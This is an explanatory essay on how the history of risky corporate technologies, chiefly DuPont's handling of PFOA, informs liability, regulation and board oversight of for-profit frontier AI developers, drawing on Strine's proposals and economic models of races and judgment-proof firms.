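# What the History of Earlier Corporate Technologies Teaches About Governing For-Profit AI Developers

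## The question and the companies it concerns

Most of the technologies that shaped modern life reached the public through companies that hoped to profit from them. These include leaded gasoline, synthetic chemicals, prescription drugs, airliners and, with a great deal of government help, nuclear power. Some did enormous good, some did enormous harm, and several did both. Artificial intelligence is now reaching the public in the same way. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. What can we learn from the earlier technologies about how governments should regulate these companies and how the companies should govern themselves?

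*Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025), an article in the Journal of Corporation Law, is the fullest attempt at an answer. Leo Strine was Chancellor and then Chief Justice of Delaware, the state whose law governs most large American companies. The article grew out of a speech in Rome in April 2024 and covers nothing after that summer. Strine disclaims any technical knowledge of AI and writes about how the law has treated corporations that can do damage.

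### Strine's argument

Strine argues that although AI is new, companies have long sold new and dangerous technologies for profit. People who forget this may decide that the old protections are useless and that society needs drastic new ones. Or they may decide that AI is so special that society should trust its developers, which Strine considers the more dangerous mistake. He answers it with the examples of tobacco, asbestos, opioids, leaded gasoline, oil spills and PFAS, the long-lasting synthetic chemicals that most people had not heard of until recently.

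Strine rejects as nonsense a common theory in corporate law that shareholders are "residual claimants", who profit only after the company has paid everyone else it owes. If the theory were true, shareholders would have good reason to avoid harming people. But companies regularly pay out profits, and shareholders often recover their whole investment and more from companies that never repair the damage their products did. He doubts that shareholders of energy companies will ever have to give back what they earned while those companies warmed the climate. A defender of the theory could reply that shareholders come after only those claims that the law recognises, and that nobody had a claim when the dividends were paid. That is a fair reply, but it means that the order of payment protects victims only if the law gives them a claim before the company pays out its profits.

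Strine also points to competition, which he compares to a soccer match with a bad referee. By the second half, even the cleanest players are committing fouls to survive. He thinks the pressure is worse now. Products compete across borders, and the first company to market with a new AI product expects the largest reward. Large investment funds push company managers for quick returns, although the people whose savings the funds manage are also workers, taxpayers and neighbours, and lose out when a company shifts its costs onto others. Corporations have also played governments off against each other on tax and labour rules. Strine does not think anyone can stop AI from advancing, but he thinks society can set the terms, since people created both AI and the limited liability company.

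This explains well why harm might recur, but it is weaker evidence of how often harm occurs, because the list contains only disasters. Strine mentions electricity, refrigeration and television in passing to show how much a technology can change daily life, but he does not ask how much damage they did or what it cost to regulate them. His one success story is the London fog, which was really coal smoke and went away once environmental rules came in. A reader who accepts the whole argument therefore still has to find out which rules worked elsewhere and what they cost.

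### Four terms

An **externality** is a cost or benefit of a firm's activity that falls on people outside the firm and does not enter its accounts. A bar that plays loud music until three in the morning counts the drinks it sells and ignores the sleep its neighbours lose. (Externalities can be pleasant too: a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door for nothing.)

Under **limited liability**, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If a kitchen fire at a restaurant destroys half the street, someone who invested $1,000 in the restaurant company may lose that money, but the neighbours cannot take the investor's house to cover their losses.

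Under a **negligence** rule, an injurer is liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. When a customer slips on spilled milk, the shop is liable if the puddle had been there for an hour, but probably not if the bottle broke ten seconds earlier.

**Strict liability** is a duty to pay for harm one causes, whether or not one was careless. Many American states apply it to dog bites, so the owner pays even if the dog had never bitten anyone before and the fence was sound.

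Suppose the restaurant company owns $50,000, carries no insurance, and starts a fire that does $1 million of damage. Even under strict liability, the neighbours collect only $50,000, and the remaining $950,000 is an externality. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. The threat of a lawsuit deters such a company too little. Strict liability therefore deters a company less when it has less to lose, which is why Strine's first two proposals belong together.

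### What Strine proposes

The article contains six main measures, four for governments and two for boards:

- Strict liability at first, for any company whose use of AI harms others.
- Liability that passes up through subsidiaries until it reaches an owner with enough money to pay.
- Coordination among the richer democracies, so that no country can attract AI companies by excusing them from responsibility.
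- Limits on corporate political spending, including approval by a supermajority of shareholders and a ban on gifts to partisan committees.
- A board committee specific to the company's industry, which watches over legal compliance and the harm its main business could do to others.
- Protected room for employees to raise concerns in good faith, with a board committee whose job includes listening to them.

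Strine's main concern about liability is proof. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm or hit by a driverless car cannot be expected to show that the software behaved unreasonably. If the company does not understand the software either, that should count against the company. Strine would accept a return to a fault-based rule once companies can reliably show that their AI is safe, and safer than human judgment alone. His more radical idea is to pass liability up the chain of companies. If even the company at the top cannot pay, he would make its individual investors pay, which would remove limited liability entirely for that kind of harm.

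The proposals for boards respond to a criticism of who sits on them. At 65% of S&P 500 companies, the chief executive is the only director who is not independent of the company, and independent directors are 63 years old on average. Few of them work in the industry they oversee, and successful people dislike admitting that they don't understand something. Strine's example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron insured itself against a fall in its own share price through entities that held almost nothing except Enron shares, so the insurance would fail when the company needed it. Strine believes the directors would have noticed this flaw if they had made management explain the arrangement. He also objects to the common practice of giving all compliance work to the audit committee, whose members are chosen for their knowledge of finance.

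Strine writes about corporations that use AI as well as those that sell it, and his running example is a bank that screens loan applicants. A frontier developer supplies a model on which the bank and thousands of other businesses may build. Strine leaves largely open how the developer and the bank should divide the costs.

### The same history in the mouths of executives

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also drew on this record in a November 2025 interview with the CBS programme 60 Minutes. He warned that AI companies could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers, kept quiet about them and did not prevent them. In the same interview, as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, Amodei said he disliked seeing "a few companies" make the decisions about AI and called for regulation. He answered "No one" when asked who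 had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of rival developer OpenAI.

The comparison overlaps with Strine's but is narrower. Amodei emphasizes companies' silence about risks, and a company can fix that by publishing what it knows. Strine is concerned with incentives, and a company that published every risk could still leave other people to bear the harm. Amodei has conceded that commercial incentives affect Anthropic, telling a podcast in February 2026 that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Critics distrust Anthropic's warnings. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded to its report of an AI-driven cyberattack by accusing people of seeking regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. He thought the aim was to regulate freely downloadable models out of existence.

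### Who the frontier developers are

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September 2026 Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. Meta and xAI also train large general-purpose models.

All five companies operate for profit, but their ownership differs. Google belongs to Alphabet. Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, and their founders hold shares with extra votes. xAI is part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, which also has outside investors, including Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors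 must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of others the company affects.

### Which laws bind them

No US federal statute requires developers to test their models for safety, and the government has relied on requests instead. A June 2026 executive order created a 30-day window in which security agencies can review powerful models before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies may decline and that the government cannot block a launch. The administration finished a testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

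In late September the five developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. As Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised internal controls on what their models can do, independent audits, and an independent board-level committee to review reports on those controls. The promised committee looks much like Strine's industry-specific committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

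Congress may go further. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court, and override state AI laws. Stan found no published text, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, plan bills on independent testing and on when AI companies are liable for harm, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

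The states have acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and neither gives the state a general power to approve models before release.

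Ordinary liability law also applies, though it is unclear how. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action in California over a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The plaintiffs argue that the autonomous nature of the incident is no defence. Strine would agree with them, but the courts have not yet decided the question.

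The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 delayed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those uses include credit scoring, Strine's example. Strine had hoped that the Act and President Biden's executive order on AI would bring Europe and the United States closer together, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

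### What kinds of evidence there are

Economists use models to work out what a profit-seeking firm would do under a given rule, such as how much it would spend on safety if it could never lose more than its assets. These models show what follows from their assumptions, but cannot show that real firms behave that way. Internal company records show what executives knew and when, but most of the available records come from companies that were sued. Inquiries and court judgments trace a single failure in detail, from the factory floor to the boardroom, but investigators already know the outcome and can find warnings that were much harder to see at the time.

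Statistical studies come closest to measuring a law's effects, especially when they can use a natural experiment, in which law or chance exposed some firms or places to a change but not others. They need many cases, so they work better for car crashes and factory injuries than for rare catastrophes. The record of industries that wrote their own safety rules is directly relevant to the White House commitment because it shows whether members keep promises that cost them money. Cases where regulation delayed a useful product, or where an agency came to serve the industry it regulated, show the drawbacks of the remedies. Comparisons of corporate forms can show whether foundation-owned or public benefit companies behave differently, but cautious founders may choose cautious forms, so the difference may come from the founders rather than the form. The conduct of the AI developers themselves is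 the most direct evidence, but it covers only a few years, and the harm from asbestos took decades to become clear.

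## Economic models of a profit-seeking firm with a risky technology

Economists usually begin with a company that cares only about money. Real managers also have consciences and reputations, but the simple case shows how much work the law has to do when those give out. Such a company takes a precaution only if

*cost of the precaution < probability that someone holds the company to account × penalty, discounted to today.*

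Suppose a chemical plant has a 10% chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage, and $20 million of new equipment would remove the risk. The expected damage is $100 million, so the plant ought to buy the equipment. If a court were certain to make the company pay for all the damage immediately, the company's expected penalty would also be $100 million, so it would buy the equipment.

If the judgment comes 20 years after the accident and the company discounts the future at 10% a year, a billion-dollar penalty is worth about $149 million today. A 10% chance of paying it is worth $14.9 million, so the company would not spend the $20 million. It would also not spend the money if the court were quick but victims could trace the accident to the plant only one time in ten, because the expected penalty would be $10 million. The same is true if the court were quick and certain but the company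 owned only $150 million, which would make the expected penalty $15 million. With both the slow court and the one-in-ten chance of tracing the accident, the company would refuse to spend even $2 million. DuPont faced a similar choice in 1984 over a chemical it used to make Teflon.

Courts can offset delay by adding interest, and can offset a one-in-ten chance of being caught by multiplying the penalty by ten. But ten times the $1 billion in damage here is $10 billion, and the threat of that penalty works only if the company has enough money to pay it.

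### Lawsuits or rules

A government can make companies pay after they do harm, or it can tell them beforehand what precautions to take. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations that determine which works better. Much of the later work builds on his.

Whether liability or safety regulation controls a risk better depends on four factors. The first is who knows more about the risk. A company usually knows its own plant better than an official does, and liability lets it use that knowledge because it chooses the precautions itself. The second is whether the company could pay for the harm. The third is whether it might escape a lawsuit altogether, as it may when the harm is spread thinly over many people or takes decades to appear. The fourth is administrative cost. Shavell (2012) showed that negligence law has a built-in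 advantage here, because courts examine a company's behaviour only when harm occurs. If one plant in a hundred has an accident, the court studies only that plant, while a safety inspector has to visit all hundred, so the court can look much more closely.

Knowledge and administrative cost generally favour liability, while firms' inability to pay for the harm they cause and their chance of escaping suit favour regulation. Shavell thought the law of the time was sensible on the whole in leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and putting serious hazards to health and the environment under direct rules. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), shows formally that neither tool is enough alone, because the regulator doesn't know how risky each firm is and some of the firms that cause harm will never pay for it. Using both is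 generally better.

There are strong reasons to use both liability and regulation for frontier AI developers. They know far more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability. But the worst accidents people fear from AI would cost more than any company owns, and a harm such as disinformation may hurt millions of people so slightly that none of them sues. This suggests relying on liability for ordinary harm and adding safety rules for catastrophic and diffuse harm. Disclosure laws like California's would then help regulators as well as inform the public, since they reduce the regulator's main disadvantage, which is knowing less about the models than developers do.

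### Companies that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how companies behave when they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even if society would be better off without the plant. Once the plant is built, the utility may also spend too little on safety.

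This problem weakens strict liability more than it weakens negligence, which counts against Strine's proposal of strict liability for AI. Suppose the chemical plant's $20 million of equipment cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 2% rather than to zero, and the company has $225 million. Under strict liability, the equipment lowers the company's expected payment from $22.5 million to $4.5 million. That saves $18 million, less than the equipment costs, so the company doesn't buy it. Under negligence, a company that buys the equipment has taken reasonable care and owes nothing even if the accident happens. The equipment then saves the full $22.5 million, so the company buys it.

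Negligence rules have their own weaknesses. The court has to know what reasonable care is, and Strine's main worry is that with AI it won't. Also, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents it still causes, so it may run a dangerous business that isn't worth its risks.

Insurance is one remedy, but companies with few assets don't want it. If someone who owns $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. The government can make insurance compulsory. If insurers can check a company's precautions, they will charge careless companies more, and in Shavell's model companies then take the right amount of care. But compulsory insurance is worse than none when insurers can't check, because a fully insured company no longer has even its own assets at risk. Shavell's example is a utility that skips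 inspections and staff training because neither affects its premium.

A minimum-assets rule is cruder. If a chemical plant's accidents might cost several million dollars but its expected losses are only $100,000, the rule could shut out owners who would gladly pay the $100,000. Shavell also considers making parent companies and shareholders liable, which is close to Strine's proposal. He notes that this reduces risk to the extent that they have money and can control the company. Direct safety rules and criminal penalties complete the list, and no remedy on it is good enough by itself.

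In some models, however, a company close to bankruptcy takes too much care, because the money it spends on safety would otherwise go to the victims of an accident. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can't happen where precautions make accidents less severe but not less likely.

Recent papers apply this argument to AI. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds all the problems together in start-ups that sell AI legal help. Their contracts limit their liability, a single customer's case costs too much to bring, and they have little money to pay if they lose. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers of the largest developers would reduce harm by more than the insurance increases it by encouraging carelessness. Trout proposes a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure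 against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not comply by buying cover from its own subsidiary. The mandate would exclude ordinary claims, since customers and courts already discipline companies for those.

Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, although the company did not fund the research. The proposal meets Shavell's condition only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. A jointly owned insurer that studies only AI developers is more likely to be able to do this than a general insurer.

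### How quickly to adopt a technology nobody understands yet

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a new technology when it doesn't yet know whether the technology will cause a disaster. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If a disaster does happen, some sectors can switch back to the old technology, but others can't and suffer the damage, which is larger the more powerful the new technology has become.

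A sector should switch when

*extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck.*

Here μ is the current belief that the technology will turn out to be disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't return to the old technology. The loss includes both the damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so the yearly gain from switching has to exceed 0.5% of the loss. After 40 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 3% and the required gain is far smaller. Sectors with the least to lose switch first, and the whole economy takes about 40 years to switch. Waiting has value because a sector that waits can still switch next year, while one that has switched may never be able to return.

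The 40-year figure is based on the new technology growing at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%. If the new one grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the potential damage also grows faster, and because a few years' delay matters less relative to the enormous output still to come.

A private firm applies the same rule, except that it counts only the damage it expects to bear itself. Its threshold for switching is therefore lower, and it switches too early. Sectors may even switch in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be terrible for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then adopt AI early in the sector that should adopt it last.

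Acemoglu and Lensman rank the remedies by how well they fix this. A separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore, fixes it completely. A single tax on all sectors delays adoption everywhere but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, so it works fully only if the sectors most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to the firms in them. When they aren't, the government can still improve on no regulation with a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors adopt freely and high-risk sectors have to wait until the technology has proved reasonably safe. Combining the sandbox with a single tax is better than using either alone. A tax collected only after a disaster would work in essentially the same way as one collected earlier, but Acemoglu and Lensman set it aside, partly because firms may not believe the government would collect it. After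 a disaster, firms would already be leaving the new technology wherever they could, so collecting the tax would not change which technology they use.

Three changes in assumptions would weaken or reverse the case for going slowly. If sectors could always return to the old technology (η = 0), each should switch as soon as the new one is better. If damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt faster, though some caution remains worthwhile. If rules can prevent misuse directly, faster adoption can be best.

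Judging by history, the most doubtful assumption is that society learns just as quickly when few sectors use the technology as when many do.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning about a technology's risks both from its use and from the passage of time. Society would have learned little about asbestos disease, for example, without using asbestos. They recommend a ceiling on how far a company may scale up the technology by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A company that stays below the ceiling is probably worried by something it has learned, and its caution also benefits society, so the regulator only has to stop companies from going too fast. The ceiling gives the best guarantee against the worst case, whatever the company privately knows. An earlier model, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), led to a fixed tax on risky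 research with a hard limit on experiments.

### Races

The models discussed so far assume that each company decides alone. In Strine's soccer analogy, players foul because the others do, and several recent models are attempts to predict when companies will behave this way.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe hurts every company equally and the winner takes nearly the whole prize. A company suffers the same harm from a catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so the severity of the catastrophe does not affect its decision to race. A penalty that fell only on the company responsible would affect that decision, provided that a court still existed to impose it.

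Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh are more hopeful, because in their models a company that holds back can lower the risk. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies two firms that can each permanently stop developing a risky technology. When the danger is small, each firm continues whatever its rival does, but when the danger is large, each prefers to stop if its rival stops too. If they can observe each other perfectly, they always stop by a definite point. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster is certain. Better monitoring usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

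*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause while safety research catches up and then start again. The firms race when risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either behavior can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models until release, because a firm that cheats can build a long lead before anyone notices. This is an argument for requiring developers to report on unreleased models.

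Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. If one developer slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit. Gan also expects the White House commitment of September 2026 not to slow the race, because it provides for audits but does not limit speed.

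These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. If the risk is 25% instead, competition for the prize explains 44% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65%. The developers' indifference to the harm they do to each other explains the rest. Even with these changes, a rule on speed is still far more effective when it binds everyone.

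### Benefits the innovator does not collect

All this suggests that companies are too eager, but they may not be eager enough, because a company that invents something useful rarely collects its whole value. Customers, imitators and people who never paid get much of it. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this out by assuming that firms keep all their output as profit.

Suppose an AI system would bring $10 billion of benefits, of which its developer would collect $1 billion, and $3 billion of expected harm. Society should want the system because its benefits exceed its expected harm. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $2 billion and would drop the project. A developer that paid for none of the harm would launch the system, even if the expected harm were $30 billion. The developer makes the right launch decision when it bears the same share of the harm as it collects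 of the benefits, which is a tenth in this example.

Precautions are different. The developer pays the whole cost of a safety test, so it will test too little unless it also bears the whole harm. Uncaptured benefits are therefore a good argument for subsidising useful products or launching them sooner, and a weaker one for excusing their makers from safety work. (The argument regains some force when the safety work delays the product, because then customers pay for it too.)

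Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, add that courts make mistakes. A company that can't predict whether a court will blame it may stay out of a business that would have done a lot of good. They propose that a regulator set safety standards in advance, and that companies meeting them pay reduced damages or sometimes none. This is nearly the opposite of Strine's strict liability. Which is better for AI depends partly on how much good the technology does that its developers can't charge for and, as Schwartzstein and Shleifer acknowledge, on whether regulators or courts are better at recognising a dangerous company.

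### What the models take as given

The size of the harm is an assumption in these models. Acemoglu and Lensman use a 20% chance of disaster. They took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10%, and doubled it to allow for lesser misuses. Gan tries 75% and 25%. The recommended speed depends heavily on these numbers, and the models can't be used to determine which is right.

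The models also make assumptions about how capable the regulator is. Acemoglu and Lensman's best tax requires the government to know the expected damage in every sector, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can work out the ideal path and enforce it. Shavell's regulator knows too little, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer's makes honest mistakes. None of these models includes a regulator who comes to serve the industry.

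## Internal company records: what firms knew and what they did

In the economic models, executives compare the cost of a precaution with the penalty they expect for skipping it. Outsiders rarely see whether real executives think that way. Their best chance comes when a lawsuit forces a company to hand over its memos and emails, or a historian finds such papers in an archive.

The most useful set of internal records comes from DuPont, the American chemical company. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), the law professor Roy Shapira and the economist Luigi Zingales used thousands of these documents to reconstruct a decision DuPont executives made in May 1984 about PFOA, a chemical that stabilises the reaction used to make Teflon.

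### What DuPont knew by 1984

DuPont began using PFOA in 1951 at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia, on the Ohio River. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of the chemical into the river, the air and unmarked landfills.

DuPont learned of PFOA's harms gradually. By the early 1960s its chief toxicologist had found that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noticed raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and a year later DuPont's own laboratory reported that PFOA killed dogs. By then DuPont also knew that PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood, so small exposures add up over the years.

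In 1981 DuPont received a study from its supplier, 3M, in which rat fetuses exposed to PFOA developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont's scientists judged the study valid. The company then monitored the babies of seven employees who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. Seven births are too few to prove much, but the rate exceeded the 20% set as alarming in DuPont's own guidelines. The company moved its female workers out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or nearby residents.

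In 1984 DuPont had employees quietly collect tap water from their homes and from public fountains. The samples contained PFOA. Nine heads of business units then met at headquarters with the chief toxicologist and legal staff. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. Although they understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, they chose to carry on, and DuPont later more than doubled its use of the chemical.

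According to the memo of the meeting, those present agreed that low-level, long-term exposure to PFOA was not a health hazard, so the documents don't support reading this as a decision to poison people for money. DuPont still relies on that belief. In a statement printed in Chicago Booth's *When It Makes Sense to Pollute*, a spokesman said the company had acted in good faith throughout, and that the juries in the later trials never heard the scientific evidence on whether PFOA caused the plaintiffs' illnesses. Zingales called the statement "highly misleading", because both sides had agreed beforehand to accept the findings of an independent science panel.

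The memo left out important details and covered safe levels for employees but not for the town, though the executives may well have believed what they wrote. In 1991, DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure. The executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued", so they were uncertain about the harm partly by choice.

### The arithmetic of the decision

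Shapira and Zingales put a price on each option. Their figures, in 1984 values, are:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits from continuing to use PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Health costs to the plant's neighbours | $369 million |
| Building and running an incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Penalties and settlements that DuPont later paid | about $100 million |

The profit figure starts from the managers' estimate that giving up PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million a year at risk. The health figure is deliberately low. It covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and only the six diseases that the science panel later linked to PFOA, among them kidney and testicular cancer. It leaves out environmental damage and lost quality of life among people who fell ill. The incinerator figure uses the 1984 memo's prices of $1 million to build and $1 million a year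 to run. At an interest rate of 5.6% after inflation, $1 million a year forever is worth just under $18 million today, and construction brings the total to just under $19 million.

On these numbers, the incinerator was worth buying even if it prevented only one illness in fifteen, because it cost about a twentieth of the health damage. DuPont could have installed it and kept making Teflon. The profits from Teflon exceed the health costs, so a defender of DuPont could argue that society was better off with Teflon and the pollution than with neither, but that comparison omits the option of making Teflon with the incinerator.

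For DuPont's shareholders the sum came out differently. They would gain from the incinerator only if

*$18.8 million < chance of punishment × $100 million.*

If the executives thought the chance of punishment was below about 19% (18.8 / 100), polluting without the incinerator made more money for shareholders, even if they foresaw the exact penalty.

The $100 million fits the 1984 value of all the payments made between 1997 and 2017, which came to about $1.14 billion, including more than $470 million from 2005. Shapira and Zingales instead describe it as the 1984 value of a single $1 billion penalty paid in 2017, which would have been only $46 million at their discount rate of 9.8%. If DuPont had expected one payment in 2017, polluting would have been profitable at any chance of punishment below 41%, so the error makes their case look weaker than it is.

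Interest rates were also unusually high in 1984. At 5% interest and 2% inflation, the same payments would have been worth about $300 million and the incinerator would have cost about $34 million, which gives a threshold of 11%. Low interest rates make companies easier to deter with distant penalties, but they don't remove the problem.

### The chance of getting caught

Nobody wrote down how likely DuPont's executives thought they were to get caught. Shapira and Zingales argue that the executives must have put the chance below 19%, because making DuPont pay took four strokes of luck.

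The Tennants, a farming family whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, found their lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. Bilott, who had spent his career defending chemical companies, spotted a single passing mention of PFOA among tens of thousands of pages. DuPont's in-house lawyer, who had held workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA, wrote candid emails without realising that the company's servers kept them. West Virginia's highest court had just ruled that people exposed to a toxic substance could claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill, which most states still do not allow. Bilott's team used settlement money to offer $400 to each resident who would give blood and answer questions. About 65,000 took part, and their data allowed the science panel to link PFOA to disease.

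If each event had an even chance, the chance of all four was about 6%. But that is the chance of the secret coming out by one particular route, and any particular route looks unlikely once someone lists the steps. An executive in 1984 would have wanted to know the chance of it coming out by any route, which was higher. For instance, 3M announced in 2000 that it was phasing out PFOA, after one of its employees took concerns to the regulator. Bilott got his lead from that announcement, and somebody else might have too.

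The government rarely caught anyone, which is a better reason to think that the executives felt safe. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered chemical companies a limited amnesty if they reported risks they had failed to disclose. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

It is less certain that the executives foresaw a large penalty. Shapira and Zingales rely on an internal description of PFOA as DuPont's "number one legal issue", but they date it to the 1980s in one place and to the early 1990s in another. If the description was written after the 1984 meeting, it is poor evidence of what the executives expected at the time. The calculation still holds, because executives who expected a smaller penalty had even less reason to buy the incinerator.

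### Why litigation, regulation and reputation failed together

For decades, none of the usual deterrents to corporate harm (lawsuits, regulation and damage to reputation) worked at DuPont, though many economists expect one to work when the others fail. Shapira and Zingales argue that all three failed because each depended on information that only DuPont and 3M had.

DuPont worked to keep victims from learning about the chemical PFOA, and people can't sue over a chemical they have never heard of. In 1994, staff sent executives numbered copies of a memo on PFOA's effects, then collected them for shredding. Once the lawsuits began, DuPont delayed them with motions, appeals and a joint investigation with the state regulator. About sixteen years passed between the first public news of PFOA and the largest settlement, $670 million in 2017.

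Regulators depended on companies to report the risks of their own chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, let companies keep selling chemicals already in use unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and that evidence was in the companies' files. Companies had a duty to report it, but a company could always persuade itself that a risk it had found was not substantial. DuPont also used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made the reports hard to connect. DuPont had originally set its own limit for PFOA in the neighbours' drinking water at 1 part per billion. The joint investigation raised it to 150 parts per billion. The EPA's limit is now 4 parts per trillion, 250 times stricter than DuPont's original limit.

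People also moved between the two sides. A state official who signed an agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out, and several of DuPont's lawyers went to work for the state agency. Such moves aren't always harmful, since some regulators enforce the law harder to impress future employers. That incentive was probably weaker in that part of West Virginia, where a chemist had few potential employers besides DuPont.

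Reputation failed as a check on DuPont because most of the people responsible had left. By 2003, when the national press began covering the pollution, 19 of the 29 members of DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no article that tied the other ten to it. Chad Holliday, chief executive for most of the 2000s, wrote a well-received book on sustainable business and later chaired the boards of Bank of America and Shell. Near the plant, the Tennants' church shunned them after they complained, and local newspapers, which depended on DuPont's advertising, attacked the plaintiffs.

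DuPont's secret became public after Bilott sent the company's documents to the EPA. Reporters quoted them, the coverage pushed regulators to act, and more victims came forward and sued.

This history gives reason to doubt that disclosure alone will control AI developers. A law that lets a company decide which of its own findings are serious enough to report has the same gap as the 1976 Act, and the gap matters most when the product is very profitable.

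### What might have changed the decision

Shapira and Zingales prefer measures that bring out information or shorten the delay before a company is penalized. They doubt that larger penalties would work alone, since a company that fears a larger penalty also has more reason to hide the evidence.

Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep at least 15% of the money recovered. Shapira and Zingales would extend this to pollution, and they guess that one of the many DuPont employees who knew about PFOA would have spoken up for tens of millions of dollars. One such employee later explained that he had kept quiet because his pay supported his family. Letting informers sue directly also prevents a slow or captured regulator from burying their evidence. California's law on frontier AI protects employees who warn of catastrophic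 risks, but it doesn't pay them.

They would also strengthen directors' duty of oversight, so that a board could no longer excuse itself by saying that nobody had told it. After questioning DuPont's chief executive under oath, Bilott came to believe that the executive had not known the worst about PFOA.

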